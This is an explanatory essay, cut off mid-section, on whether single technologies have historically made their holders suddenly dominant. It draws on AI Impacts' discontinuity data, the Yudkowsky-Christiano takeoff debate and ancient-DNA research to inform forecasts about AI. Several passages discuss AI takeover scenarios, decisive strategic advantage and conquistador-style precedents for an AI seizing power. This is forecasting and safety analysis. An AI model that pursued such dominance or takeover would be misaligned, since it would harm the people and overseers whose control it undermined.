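# Has one technology ever made its holders suddenly dominant? The historical evidence and what it implies for advanced AI

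## The "cheat code" claim, its rival, and four tests for telling them apart

New technologies have repeatedly changed which human groups hold power over others, but writers disagree about how this usually happens. Some describe a group that finds a capability its rivals lack and overpowers them before they can respond. Such a capability is informally called a "cheat code", after the hidden commands that make a video game player unbeatable. Others describe levelling up, in which capability grows by many small steps in many places and spreads until most societies have it. Archaeologists, military historians and economists have gathered evidence on both views. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use that evidence to help judge whether whoever first builds a very capable AI system would leave everyone else behind.

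### One group figures something out

Dwarkesh Patel introduced his 2024 podcast interview with the geneticist David Reich by describing the human past as "again and again a story of one group figuring 'something' out" and then wiping out nearly all the others. He gave two examples: a band of 1,000 to 10,000 modern humans who replaced the other human species, and the Yamnaya, horse-riding herders who spread into Europe about 5,000 years ago. Both examples come from research on ancient DNA, which is better evidence of who left descendants than of why they did.

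Patel gave a fuller version later that year in an interview with Spencer Greenberg, *Human evolution and AI evolution* (2024). He described a world of small, separate groups, one of which makes a discovery and displaces the rest. Its descendants spread and divide until one of their groups makes the next discovery and displaces everyone else in turn. He placed the first farmers of the Near East, who displaced hunter-gatherers in Europe, between the early modern humans and the Yamnaya. He also warned that this was an amateur's reading after a couple of weeks of preparation. He was confident about the outcome but said he did not know what the early modern humans had figured out, so the word "something" stands in for a cause he could not name.

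Two years later, Patel (2026) applied the idea to AI in *Si Sheppard*, an episode about the few hundred Spaniards who brought down the Aztec and Inca empires. He wrote that an AI takeover, which people treat as unprecedented science fiction, "would not be the first time an alien force" used better technology and diplomatic cunning to take over a much larger and older order. In this version, technology is no longer the only cause. Patel put the share of native fighters in the conquistadors' forces at 99 per cent.

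His two statements also need different amounts of evidence. One well-documented conquest is enough to show that a takeover would not be the first of its kind. A historian would have to count many cases, including inventions that were not followed by conquest, to show that this happens "again and again".

### Levelling up

Some of the most explicit defenders of the gradual picture are people who argue about AI. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether AI systems would improve their own capabilities very quickly, an event nicknamed "foom". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog essay on that debate and its sequel, Hanson expected AI to resemble the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In this view, many people improve different devices over decades, and each device gives the next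 inventor a place to start, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. The world changes as a result, but nobody can date industrialisation to a particular day.

Paul Christiano, the researcher who took up the gradualist side after Hanson, gave a reason for this. If someone can build an impressive machine this year, someone could probably have built a slightly worse one last year, and it would already have been useful. Transformative inventions should therefore rarely appear without forerunners. He made a testable forecast from this idea, that the world economy will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows just under 3 per cent a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 per cent a year. Christiano still put the chance of a sudden transition at about one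 in three.

Besides forerunners, the levelling-up picture includes diffusion, the spread of a technology or practice from those who first had it to others. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects explosive economic growth from AI, pointed out to Patel that Britain and the Netherlands industrialised first and that other countries caught up later, after their institutions and cultures had held them back for a time. He expects AI to follow the same course. His colleague Tamay Besiroglu added that many firms and organisations would bring about the change, and that no single laboratory's decisions would determine it.

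Patel himself has argued for part of this picture. When he questioned Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander about their scenario of very fast AI progress, he said that inventors mostly try things without a plan, and that several arrive at the same invention in parallel once the general level of technology permits the experiment. His example was deep learning, which had to wait for progress in the unrelated business of video games. Kokotajlo objected that small AI companies with a clear aim have repeatedly overtaken large ones with more researchers and computing power, which should not happen if the number of attempts decides who succeeds.

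If the levelling-up picture is right, lead times (the time between the first holder getting a capability and the next one getting it) should be short, and several inventors should reach the same device at about the same date. Leads should also shrink, because followers can copy what pioneers had to discover. The cheat-code claim instead implies a single origin, no useful forerunners, and a lead that lasts until the rivals have lost. Both sides can agree that the world ends up transformed, so the size of the final change is not evidence for either.

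### What AI forecasters want to know

If AI advances gradually and spreads, people will have time to test weaker systems and involve governments, but no single actor will control the result. If it advances suddenly in one place, there will be little warning, and what happens to everyone may depend on the first developer's preparations.

Takeoff is forecasters' term for the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and they disagree about whether it will be fast or slow. A leader might gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. A fast takeoff need not give anyone such a lead. For example, if three developers go through takeoff in the same month, each faces two rivals of similar strength.

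### Four tests

Comparing AI with whole historical episodes has settled little. Forecasters take base rates from a reference class, a set of past cases they judge similar, and Astral Codex Ten describes how choosing the class degenerates into "reference class tennis". One side says AI is an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution, so it will be slow, and the other replies that AI is an invention like the atomic bomb, so it will be fast. Breaking each episode into separate questions is more useful, and four questions cover what the cheat-code claim asserts.

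A capability advances suddenly if it gains many years of progress, at the previous rate, all at once, on a measure that the historian has stated. Fast progress in small steps is not sudden. Alexander told Patel that there is "a big difference between discontinuous and very fast": even if AI systems enclosed the sun in a shell of solar collectors within five years, there would be a record of simulations, trials and failed designs, each a little ahead of the last.

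Dominance means that the holders conquer, displace or dictate to rivals who lack the capability. A richer economy or a won battle is not enough.

A case passes the attribution test if the technology was the main cause of its holders' dominance. The usual competing causes are disease, allies, numbers and better organisation, and sometimes the technology is inseparable from them. In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich told Patel that human history is a story of populations expanding at others' expense. He credits the expansions to packages of tools, institutions and practices that work together, not to a single technology as the cheat-code claim would. He also describes neighbours who copy the winners, and winners who later fragment and lose their technology.

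Exclusivity, finally, requires that rivals could not copy or counter the capability in time. "In time" means before the contest was over.

An invented case shows how the tests work. Two islands, Oru and Keb, lie 30 nautical miles apart and raid each other in canoes that travel at 2.5 knots. For as long as anyone can remember, canoes on both islands have become a tenth of a knot faster each decade. Then Oru's builders add a sail that raises their canoes' speed to 4.5 knots, and ten years later Oru rules Keb.

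The case passes the suddenness test because the sail added two knots at once, equal to 200 years of progress at the old rate. It also passes the dominance test. Attribution is harder to establish. If an epidemic had struck Keb shortly before the war and one of Keb's clans had fought for Oru, a historian might credit the sail with very little. But the case for crediting the sail would be much stronger if Oru had attacked in the year of the epidemic, with the same allies but only paddled canoes, and had lost. Exclusivity depends on whether Oru could complete the conquest before Keb copied the sail. Keb's builders saw the sail on the first day of the war and took twelve years to launch their own, while the conquest took ten, so Oru's advantage remained exclusive with two years to spare. Had Keb's builders needed only three years, the same invention would have led to a war between two sailing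 fleets.

The value of a lead depends on how long its holder needs to exploit it. Erdil and Patel disagreed over this. Patel suggested that a country one year ahead during explosive growth might win a war decisively. Erdil doubted that its leaders would dare to try, since even the missiles Russia had in 1970 or 1980 might still deter an attacker with today's weapons. Patel responded with a point from the writer Gwern that if a century of progress happens within a decade, countries will overtake one another in different weapons and industries, making the period less stable than the Industrial Revolution. At that pace, a one-year lead equals ten years of ordinary progress, and whether that is enough for a decisive win depends on what the weaker side can still destroy.

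### Jumps without dominance, and dominance without jumps

Small changes to the story of the two islands are enough to separate suddenness from dominance.

| | Dominance | No dominance |
|---|---|---|
| **Jump** | Oru's sail adds two knots, and Oru conquers Keb before Keb can copy it | Oru's sail adds two knots, Keb has sails of its own within three years, and neither island conquers the other |
| **No jump** | Oru's paddled canoes stay a tenth of a knot ahead, and Oru conquers Keb | Canoes on both islands improve by a tenth of a knot per decade, and neither island conquers the other |

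If the cheat-code claim is right, the great shifts of power belong mostly in the cell where a jump and dominance coincide. If levelling up is the rule, most advances belong in the two cells without dominance. Dominance without a jump fits neither claim well, and some writers on AI put the Spanish conquests there. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* rates the invaders' technology and cunning as "better but not that much better". A speaker in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* calls Spanish armour "similar but better" than the Aztecs' and still thinks it mattered a great deal. If they are right, evidence that AI progress is smooth would not be enough to show that nobody can dominate with it.

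### How a gradual advance can have an abrupt result

A small lead can decide a contest when the result depends on a threshold. At 2.5 knots the crossing from Oru to Keb takes twelve hours, so if the night lasts ten, Keb's sentries always see the raiders coming. At 3 knots it takes ten hours, and a fleet that leaves at dusk lands in the dark. If paddled canoes gain a tenth of a knot per decade, going from 2.5 to 3 knots takes fifty years, and no single year stands out on a graph of canoe speeds. But if Oru is one decade ahead of Keb, only Oru can launch surprise raids during those ten years.

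Let *c*(*t*) be capability in year *t* and *T* the level that the task requires. Even if capability rises smoothly, success switches from impossible to possible in the year *c*(*t*) first reaches *T*, because the task has a threshold.

Astral Codex Ten gives a version for AI in which a system's effective IQ triples every year, though researchers can measure it only vaguely. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, but when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, even though the growth rate is the same. If a rival's system is always one year behind, it has an IQ of 5 when the leader's has 15, and neither can do much. With the same one-year gap, the rival's system is still at 66 when the leader's reaches 200.

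Yudkowsky thinks the underlying progress will also be discontinuous. He argues that no slightly worse atomic bomb came before the first one. He also points out that humans have about four times as many neurons as chimpanzees, which have about four times as many as rhesus monkeys, yet only the step to humans led to spaceships. Christiano answers that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for making technology, so a large improvement was easy to make and came quickly once selection favoured it. The essay compares this to a company that makes excellent products for years without a sales department and then opens one. Forecasters call such unused potential an overhang. AI developers work directly on usefulness, so Christiano expects them to leave few overhangs. Yudkowsky replies that evolution never selected humans for building nuclear plants either, and that the general intelligence early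 humans used for flint axes and water pouches was enough to build them.

In his conversation with Greenberg, Patel mentioned a related argument by Quintin Pope, a writer on AI. Pope argues that early human groups kept losing what they had learned, so they made a great deal of progress at once when they became able to retain it. AI developers can already train each new model on the old model's data, so that gain is no longer available to them. Pope counts this against a fast takeoff.

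His argument leaves other overhangs possible. *Foom & Doom 1* argues for a large one, in which a future kind of AI, different from today's language models, might need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence. The scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions. The smaller estimate is speculative. If it is right, the discoverer could pull ahead quickly, but an informed rival would also need little research to catch up. The discoverer's advantage would then last only as long as the secret did, unless the system could win before then.

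## Sudden jumps in technological trends: how often they have happened

Applying the suddenness test to real inventions requires records of how some measure improved over time and a rule for what counts as a jump. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, collects such records to help learn whether AI is likely to advance suddenly. The group updated it until March 2021. It covers trends as different as the height of buildings, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the playing strength of chess programs.

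### How AI Impacts measures a jump

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers gathered about ninety possible examples of sudden technological progress by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty on their website and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. For each example they pursued, they looked for a measure that the invention should have improved and that had historical data available. For the cotton gin, which removes the seeds from cotton, they used the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day. They eventually examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, leaving around fifty suggestions unfinished or untouched.

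For every new record in a trend, they estimated how fast the measure had been improving by taking the average rate between the previous record and some earlier one, which they chose by judgement. If a trend had been flat for decades and then steepened, they could use the steep part alone. They treated progress as either linear (the same amount every year) or exponential (the same percentage every year) and seldom looked for a curve that fitted better.

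Suppose the last record was *x*₀ in year *t*₀, the new one is *x*₁ in year *t*₁, and the measure had been improving by *r* per year. The size of the jump in years, *D*, is then

*D* = (*x*₁ − *x*₀) / *r* − (*t*₁ − *t*₀)

The size of a jump, in years, is the time the improvement would have taken at the old rate minus the time it actually took. If the trend is exponential, the same formula works with the logarithms of the records. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. Because the formula subtracts the years that passed, it doesn't count a jump when a field stalls for a century and then returns to its old trend all at once.

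Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature, are a good example. Physicists first discovered superconductivity in 1911, in mercury below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). By 1986 they had raised the record to around 30 kelvin, and AI Impacts puts the rate of progress before the jump at 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 physicists found that a ceramic made of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen superconducts at over 90 kelvin. That gain of about 60 kelvin would have taken 146 years at the old rate but took one, so the jump put progress about 145 years ahead. AI Impacts' own figure, which does not rest on these rounded temperatures, is 140 years.

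In the last step, a researcher judged whether the trend before each jump was clear enough for the new record to fall well outside any plausible continuation of it. If so, AI Impacts calls the jump robust. The 1987 superconductor met this test. A related ceramic from 1986 was 26 years ahead of the trend but did not, because the earlier records had been uneven. Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, was 1,465 years ahead of the earlier trend in Atlantic crossing speeds. It is not among the large robust cases either, presumably because so few earlier crossings are on record.

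### Ten events worth more than a century

Katja Grace (2020) reported the group's results in *Discontinuous progress in history*. Ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. Another 53 events were smaller or less robust. Five of these were robust but moderate, and the other 48 departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but in records too unclear for this to be remarkable. Grace's article gives the number of trends as 37 at the start and 38 at the end, and AI Impacts' tables have 38.

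An earlier summary by the group listed 68 jumps of more than ten years in 17 trends, 37 of them longer than a century. The later tables list 88 jumps in 20 trends, 39 of them longer than a century. The researchers had added trends in the meantime and had tried in 2019 to make their methods more consistent, which probably explains most of the difference. Both summaries count every jump, even when one event produced jumps in several trends, so the 88 jumps come from only 63 events.

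| Event | Measure | Jump in years | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Much larger version |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | Much larger version |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | First success at a feat |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Better repeat of that feat |
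| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Much larger version |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | First success at a feat |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 | Much larger version |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | New principle |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | First success at a feat |
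| Yttrium superconductor, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | New class of material |

Four of the ten were much larger versions of things people already made. The tallest structures had grown from five metres to thirteen over seven thousand years before the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. As far as Grace could tell, it was built because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea. The George Washington Bridge in New York was also partly a new idea, because its designer relied on an unconfirmed theory that a long deck needs less stiffening.

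Four others set records for the speed of sending something across the Atlantic. The missile's record is hypothetical, since AI Impacts counted the speed at which it could have carried a weapon across. AI Impacts' measure of speed helps explain these jumps, because a vehicle has no transatlantic speed until it can cross the ocean. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend set by passenger liners. But aeroplanes could not fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. The jump was so large partly because aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years before one could make the crossing.

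A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so by Grace's rough calculation it must travel at about 7,000 knots to cover even the shortest transatlantic distance. The fastest aircraft on AI Impacts' list averaged 288 knots. The first missile with that range was therefore going to break the record by a wide margin whenever it flew, unless aircraft had caught up first. Grace points out that someone following the progress of rockets could have predicted this jump.

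The superconductor and the atomic bomb depended on new science. Over about a thousand years, chemists had raised the power of explosives from roughly half to twice that of the same weight of TNT. The atomic bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as their weight in TNT. If the earlier progress was exponential, power had doubled every 500 years, and the bomb added about eleven doublings, or some 5,600 years of progress. AI Impacts' own estimate is about 7,000 years. If the earlier progress was linear, the bomb was about three million years ahead.

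The jump disappears, however, when explosive power is measured per dollar. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, cost about $23 billion in 2018 money, and AI Impacts found no clear evidence that atomic bombs did better than ordinary explosives on this measure. Power per kilogram matters more to a government that wants to destroy a city with one aircraft, but the first atomic bombs may have been no advance for a government that wants the most destruction from a fixed budget.

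A jump can also begin a period of faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of these a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that someone should check. Superconducting temperatures, for example, rose by 5.7 kelvin a year after 1987, about fourteen times the old rate. But some jumps were followed by long periods without a new record. After about a century of pyramid building, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, and the *Great Eastern* remained the largest ship by many measures for forty years.

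### Famous inventions that were not jumps

Many inventions regarded as revolutionary left no clear jump in the records. AI Impacts looked for the effect of penicillin on syphilis, one of its main early uses. Deaths in the United States fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely, and neither deaths nor cases show a jump of ten years' progress. An effective drug already existed, and penicillin does not appear to have worked much better in patients who took it, but it was far less unpleasant, so patients were more likely to get treatment. AI Impacts also lists the Haber process, which turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia for fertiliser, among the major inventions that did not meet its definition of a jump.

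Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of the previous trend, but the data are poor, and American cotton production was already growing just as fast before it. Breech-loading rifles, which soldiers load from the rear of the barrel, did not raise the record for firing rate because other guns were already about as fast. They may have been a jump on some measure that combines several qualities, but AI Impacts did not check this. Particle accelerators, telecommunications capacity and the strength of chess programs between 1984 and 2018 all improved fairly smoothly.

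Printing is harder to classify. Western European book production had been doubling every 104 years and began doubling every 43 years after Gutenberg's press. But the jump at that date was not much larger than others in nearby centuries, and book prices had already fallen by a similar amount not long before, when paper seems to have replaced parchment. Printing sped up progress, but AI Impacts could not establish that it put its first owners centuries ahead on any measure.

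### Competition and thresholds

Paul Christiano expects jumps to be rare where they would matter most, because valuable improvements attract people who want to profit from them. The more people search, the more of the easy improvements they find, and the more work it takes to get far ahead of everyone else. A large improvement that takes little work should therefore remain only where few people have looked for it, usually because it was not worth much to them.

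AI Impacts' cases fit this fairly well. The researchers separated measures of what a product is for, such as the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day, from measures of features that are useful but not the main purpose, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends in product features had an average of 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 trends had an average of 0.7. The six trends closest to a product's purpose had only two jumps in total, neither of them large. The Paris Gun may be an extreme example. Grace suggests that engineers could have fired a shell 25 miles into the air some time earlier, but nobody had a good reason to do so. She leaves open whether effort makes trends smoother. Features are also easier to measure than overall performance, so researchers are more likely to find jumps in them.

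Competition among shipping companies is a closer test. They raced for the Blue Riband, a title for the fastest passenger liner, and their crossing times improved steadily. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, a separate study by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, reports no jumps in liner crossings between 1833 and 1952. AI Impacts found one, of ten years, when the liner *Oregon* set a record in 1884. Aircraft designers also competed, and their speed records between 1903 and 1976 include only one jump, of 19 years. Both industries progressed much as Christiano would expect, but the record for crossing the Atlantic still jumped by 351 years when aeroplanes gained the range to compete with ships.

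Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano rests on thresholds like this one. He accepts that something always improves smoothly before a breakthrough, but denies that usefulness has to improve smoothly with it. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew at a fifth of the speed of their successful plane. A reactor that almost sustained a chain reaction did exist before the first one that succeeded, but only an hour before. He also compares two reactors, one in which each neutron produces an average of 0.999 new neutrons and one in which it produces 1.001. After 10,000 generations, the first has about one 22,000th of the neutrons it started with, while the second has about 22,000 times as many. An engineer who plotted only the number of new neutrons per neutron would see a change of 0.2 per cent.

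Christiano answers that the Wright brothers' aeroplane had to become much better before it was important, which is why so few people were working on it. As aeroplanes improved, an industry grew around them, and progress became harder to monopolise. Several of the ten events support him. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send a message of 98 words. At that rate, a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after roughly a month, and eight years passed before another one worked. Alcock and Brown's flight did not start a passenger service.

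The atomic bomb supports Yudkowsky's view, since it was a usable weapon within weeks of the first test. But the circumstances were special. Uranium and plutonium were extremely scarce, and the United States was at war, so the engineers had little incentive to build a weak version first. By the time physicists learned that a bomb was possible, it was also already worth developing on a huge scale. When the first version of a technology barely works, as with the telegraph cable of 1858, competitors usually have time to respond.

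### How far to trust the counts

Twelve of AI Impacts' 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contain a large robust jump. The researchers treat this as a loose upper bound on the frequency for technologies in general, because they asked people to send them jumps and paid for good suggestions. Even in this collection, which favours sudden advances, large robust jumps account on average for only 14 per cent of all the progress in the trends. Grace nevertheless concluded that jumps are more common than she had thought, partly because the group found many where it had not been looking for them.

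A researcher could also invent a measure that jumps. AI Impacts tried to avoid this by excluding contrived measures and those that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. Reasonable measures can still give very different answers. AI Impacts used naval ships as a stand-in for all ships. If naval ships were growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But their growth had been accelerating, and a curve that allows for this reduces the lead to 11 or 13 years. Sempere instead counted the years until someone built a longer ship and got 41.

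His figures for the fastest journey around the world show the same problem with a single record. In 1931, travellers by aeroplane beat the two-year-old record by 13 days. The record had been falling by about a day a year, so the jump put it 11 years ahead of the trend. If every halving of the time counts as equal progress, the jump is 40.5 years, nearly four times as long. Both are moderate jumps by AI Impacts' definition. Such choices do not change the atomic bomb's classification, as long as the measure is explosive power by weight.

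In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere estimated how common jumps are using fifty technologies that had not been chosen for being sudden. He took them from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology and judged each one, mostly after reading its article. He thought that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He rated the jumps in 12 of the fifty technologies (24 per cent) as big: aviation, nuclear technology, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors and the copying of DNA.

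This is lower than AI Impacts' 32 per cent but in one way more surprising, because Sempere, unlike AI Impacts, did not start from a collection of suspected jumps. He also considered it much higher than the 5 per cent that some participants in the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano had assumed. His method is less rigorous, though, because he relied on his own impressions instead of fitting trends. He suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many, and guessed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave four in fifty, or 8 per cent.

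A researcher from AI Impacts checked this guess against the technologies that both studies covered. Sempere had rated seven of them as big jumps, and AI Impacts had found large robust jumps in three of those seven. If the same share of his 12 big jumps met that standard, about five of the fifty technologies would qualify, or 10 per cent. Seven cases are too few for a precise correction, and Sempere thinks that requiring jumps to be "robust" excludes real ones that lack good data, such as the fall in book prices after Gutenberg. It seems fair to estimate that roughly 8 to 24 per cent of technologies have a big jump at some point in their history.

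The chance in any one year is much smaller, and it depends on where the count starts. The average wait for a big jump in Sempere's list is 1,055 years from the first mention of each technology, which suggests a chance of about 0.1 per cent a year. AI Impacts' average for large robust jumps is the same. But people used petroleum and dreamed of flight for millennia before anyone did serious engineering on either. When Sempere left out printing and counted from 1750, or later for newer technologies, the average wait fell to 88 years, which suggests a chance of about 1 per cent a year.

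### What the ten events did for their owners

Most of the ten jumps, including those made by a pyramid, a bridge and a superconductor, could hardly have given anyone power over a rival. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years before its owners sold it. It then laid the second successful transatlantic telegraph cable. The cables carried messages for people on both sides of the ocean. Alcock and Brown crossed the Atlantic in a modified bomber, but they did so after the First World War, competing for a newspaper's prize.

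Only three of the ten were weapons. In 1918, Germany used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away, but its shells were small, its barrel wore out quickly and it could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. The Germans meant it to break Parisian morale, and they lost the war that year. The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in August 1957, and the United States first launched its own, the Atlas, the same year. The missile was clearly a sudden advance, but no country had it exclusively for long enough to carry out a conquest.

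That leaves the atomic bomb, which only the United States had for a few years. Even if this monopoly brought real political power, which historians dispute, at most one of the ten largest jumps made its owner dominant. AI Impacts did not choose its trends to study power, so one in ten is not a general rate. But these cases do show that a technology can jump a century ahead of its past trend without much effect on its owner's rivals.

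A society can also suddenly face a large technological gap without any jump in the world record. A commenter on Sempere's list asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the point of view of the Aztecs or of Tokugawa Japan, which had largely closed itself to foreigners. Even if European ships had grown gradually, people who had never seen them would have encountered centuries of growth all at once.

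## Population replacements in prehistory: one invention or a package?

Prehistory provides what looks like the strongest evidence that one technology can make its holders suddenly dominant. More than once, a population spread across a continent, and the people already living there left few or no descendants. Geneticists estimate how much of a population's ancestry came from newcomers by extracting ancient DNA from bones and teeth and comparing it with the DNA of earlier and later people.

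A high estimate of population replacement is good evidence of dominance, but the DNA of later generations could look much the same whether the newcomers had killed the earlier inhabitants, brought a disease or raised more children. To decide whether a technology was responsible, archaeologists need other evidence, such as tools, animal bones and traces of infection.

### Modern humans leave Africa

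Seventy thousand years ago, modern humans shared the world with several other kinds of human, including Neanderthals in western Eurasia and Denisovans farther east. Only modern humans remain, and those outside Africa descend mostly from one small founding group. Patel puts its size at 1,000 to 10,000 people, but David Reich gave no number when he spoke to Patel in *How One Small Tribe Conquered the World 70,000 Years Ago*. Reich said that nobody knows where the founders lived, and dated them to thousands or even tens of thousands of years before their descendants mixed with Neanderthals about 50,000 years ago.

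The founders who took over a continent were a tiny group, but Reich thinks that size was ordinary, so it is no evidence that they knew anything their neighbours did not. DNA from African hunter-gatherers, some of whom lived 15,000 years ago, shows many groups of a few hundred people who hardly ever had children with outsiders. Such groups lose genetic diversity over time and regain it when they merge with others. The founders' descendants spread so successfully that they merged with few other groups, which kept their diversity low.

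Reich compares the first emigrants to sparks from a forest fire in the Near East. Some reached Europe and western Siberia between 45,000 and 40,000 years ago, but these groups died out, as the Neanderthals did. Geneticists have DNA from only a couple of dozen of these emigrants, many of whom had a Neanderthal ancestor within the previous two to eight generations. Most of the ancestors of today's Eurasians left the Near East in a later wave, after 39,000 years ago. Reich told Patel that this was "not a triumphal march of superiority and inferiority", and that chance largely determined which group prevailed in any one place. If the first emigrants had carried a decisive invention, more of their settlements should have lasted.

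### Sudden change or slow accumulation

Relatives of modern humans had children with the ancestors of Neanderthals between 200,000 and 300,000 years ago, but no takeover of Eurasia followed, so something changed before modern humans later succeeded. Bigger brains are an unlikely explanation, since the common ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans probably already had brains as large as ours.

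The archaeologist Richard Klein has argued that a genetic mutation about 50,000 years ago suddenly changed how the brain worked, perhaps by making fully modern language possible, and that art, ornaments and more varied tools followed. If he is right, the advantage was biological and Neanderthals could not have copied it.

Geneticists have not found such a mutation. Reich suspects that the change was cultural and "hardly genetic", though he warns that the question is outside his expertise. The best genetic evidence about speech comes from David Gokhman, Liran Carmel and colleagues, who mapped which genes were turned up or down in Neanderthals, Denisovans and modern humans. The changes found only in modern humans were concentrated in genes that shape the voice box and throat. But every living population has these changes, and some populations in southern Africa began to separate from the rest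 about 200,000 years ago. Unless later interbreeding spread them, the changes are at least that old, which is too early to explain an expansion that began about 140,000 years later.

In 2000, Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks made the best-known case for slow accumulation. They argued that the supposed novelties of 50,000 years ago had appeared in Africa much earlier, at different times and places. The change looks abrupt in Europe because people arrived there with habits their ancestors had developed elsewhere. In 2023, Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will defended a version of this view in which complex behaviour came and went in different parts of Africa instead of building up steadily.

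Emily Hallett and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature* that from about 70,000 years ago people in Africa lived in a wider range of habitats, including forests and deserts. This change came before the successful expansion into Eurasia and may help explain why earlier departures failed. The finding falls between the two positions, because the change began at a fairly definite time, as Klein would expect, but consisted of many local skills rather than one discovery.

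A more specific candidate is projectile weapons, such as bows and arrows. Joseph Henrich told Patel in *Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* that some researchers think the expanding groups had them. He added that people have repeatedly gained and lost the bow, and that Aboriginal Australians never had it, although their ancestors settled a whole continent. He thinks better connections between groups may have mattered more, because DNA suggests that Neanderthals lived in very small groups and that the expanding population was larger, but he said researchers "definitely don't know exactly what it was".

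### Reich's proposal about the Neanderthals

In 2026 Reich suggested a different history of the earlier meeting. In the usual model, only about 5 per cent of Neanderthal DNA came from the modern human lineage, yet that 5 per cent includes both the Neanderthals' mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers, and their Y chromosome, which sons inherit from their fathers. If each independently had a 5 per cent chance of coming from that lineage, the chance of both doing so would be 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400.

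In *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, Reich suggests to Patel that a population in the Caucasus or East Africa began making stone tools in a new way between 300,000 and 400,000 years ago, using carefully prepared cores of high-quality stone. In his account, some of its members spread into Europe and had children with the people already there. If they took a tenth of their ancestry from local people at each of 28 stages, only about 5 per cent of their DNA would come from the original population by the end. The result would be the Neanderthals, who had mostly local genes but made the newcomers' tools. Other members spread into Africa, mixed less and became the ancestors of everyone alive today.

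Reich admits that the proposal leaves a gap. If the travellers passed their customs from mother to daughter and brought in local men, they would have kept their mitochondrial DNA but not their Y chromosomes. If customs passed from father to son, the reverse would be true. Either way, something else, such as natural selection or prejudice against people with a local parent, has to explain why the other kind of DNA also survived. Reich said the proposal is "probably" wrong.

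An invention could have spread across Europe with its makers and left only a 5 per cent trace in the DNA, so geneticists who look for replacements may miss some important technologies. Whether or not this happened, archaeologists know that Neanderthals and early modern humans made similar stone tools, so those tools cannot explain why one group later replaced the other.

The spread of modern humans clearly passes the dominance test, although it took many thousands of years. Whether it was sudden depends on the measure. The area they occupied grew abruptly, but their skills may have grown slowly, and nobody has a good enough record of either for AI Impacts' calculation. The case fails the attribution test for now because researchers cannot identify the technology responsible. For the same reason, we cannot judge whether the technology was exclusive to modern humans, though Neanderthals had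 opportunities to copy them because the two groups raised children together.

### Herders from the steppe

The expansion from the steppe is much better documented. Yamnaya herders lived north of the Black and Caspian Seas from about 3300 to 2600 BC. Archaeologists had long known that new styles of pottery and burial spread across Europe around that time. Early in the twentieth century many of them credited invaders, and the Nazis turned this into a story of conquering Aryans. After the war, archaeologists became wary of explaining new pots by new people. They also had a good argument against a mass migration, because Europe was full of farmers and the steppe was thinly populated. Even a conquest by so few people might have left Europeans' ancestry much the same, just as British rulers controlled India for generations and hardly changed the ancestry of its people.

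Ancient DNA showed that the migration was real. *Massive migration from the steppe was a source for Indo-European languages* (Haak, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2015) compared the DNA of 94 ancient Europeans. The Corded Ware people of Germany, named after their pottery, got about three quarters of their ancestry from people like the Yamnaya, who had lived 2,600 kilometres away. The researchers concluded that the migration was fairly sudden, because the earliest Corded Ware people had the most steppe ancestry. If people had trickled in over many centuries, that ancestry should have risen gradually.

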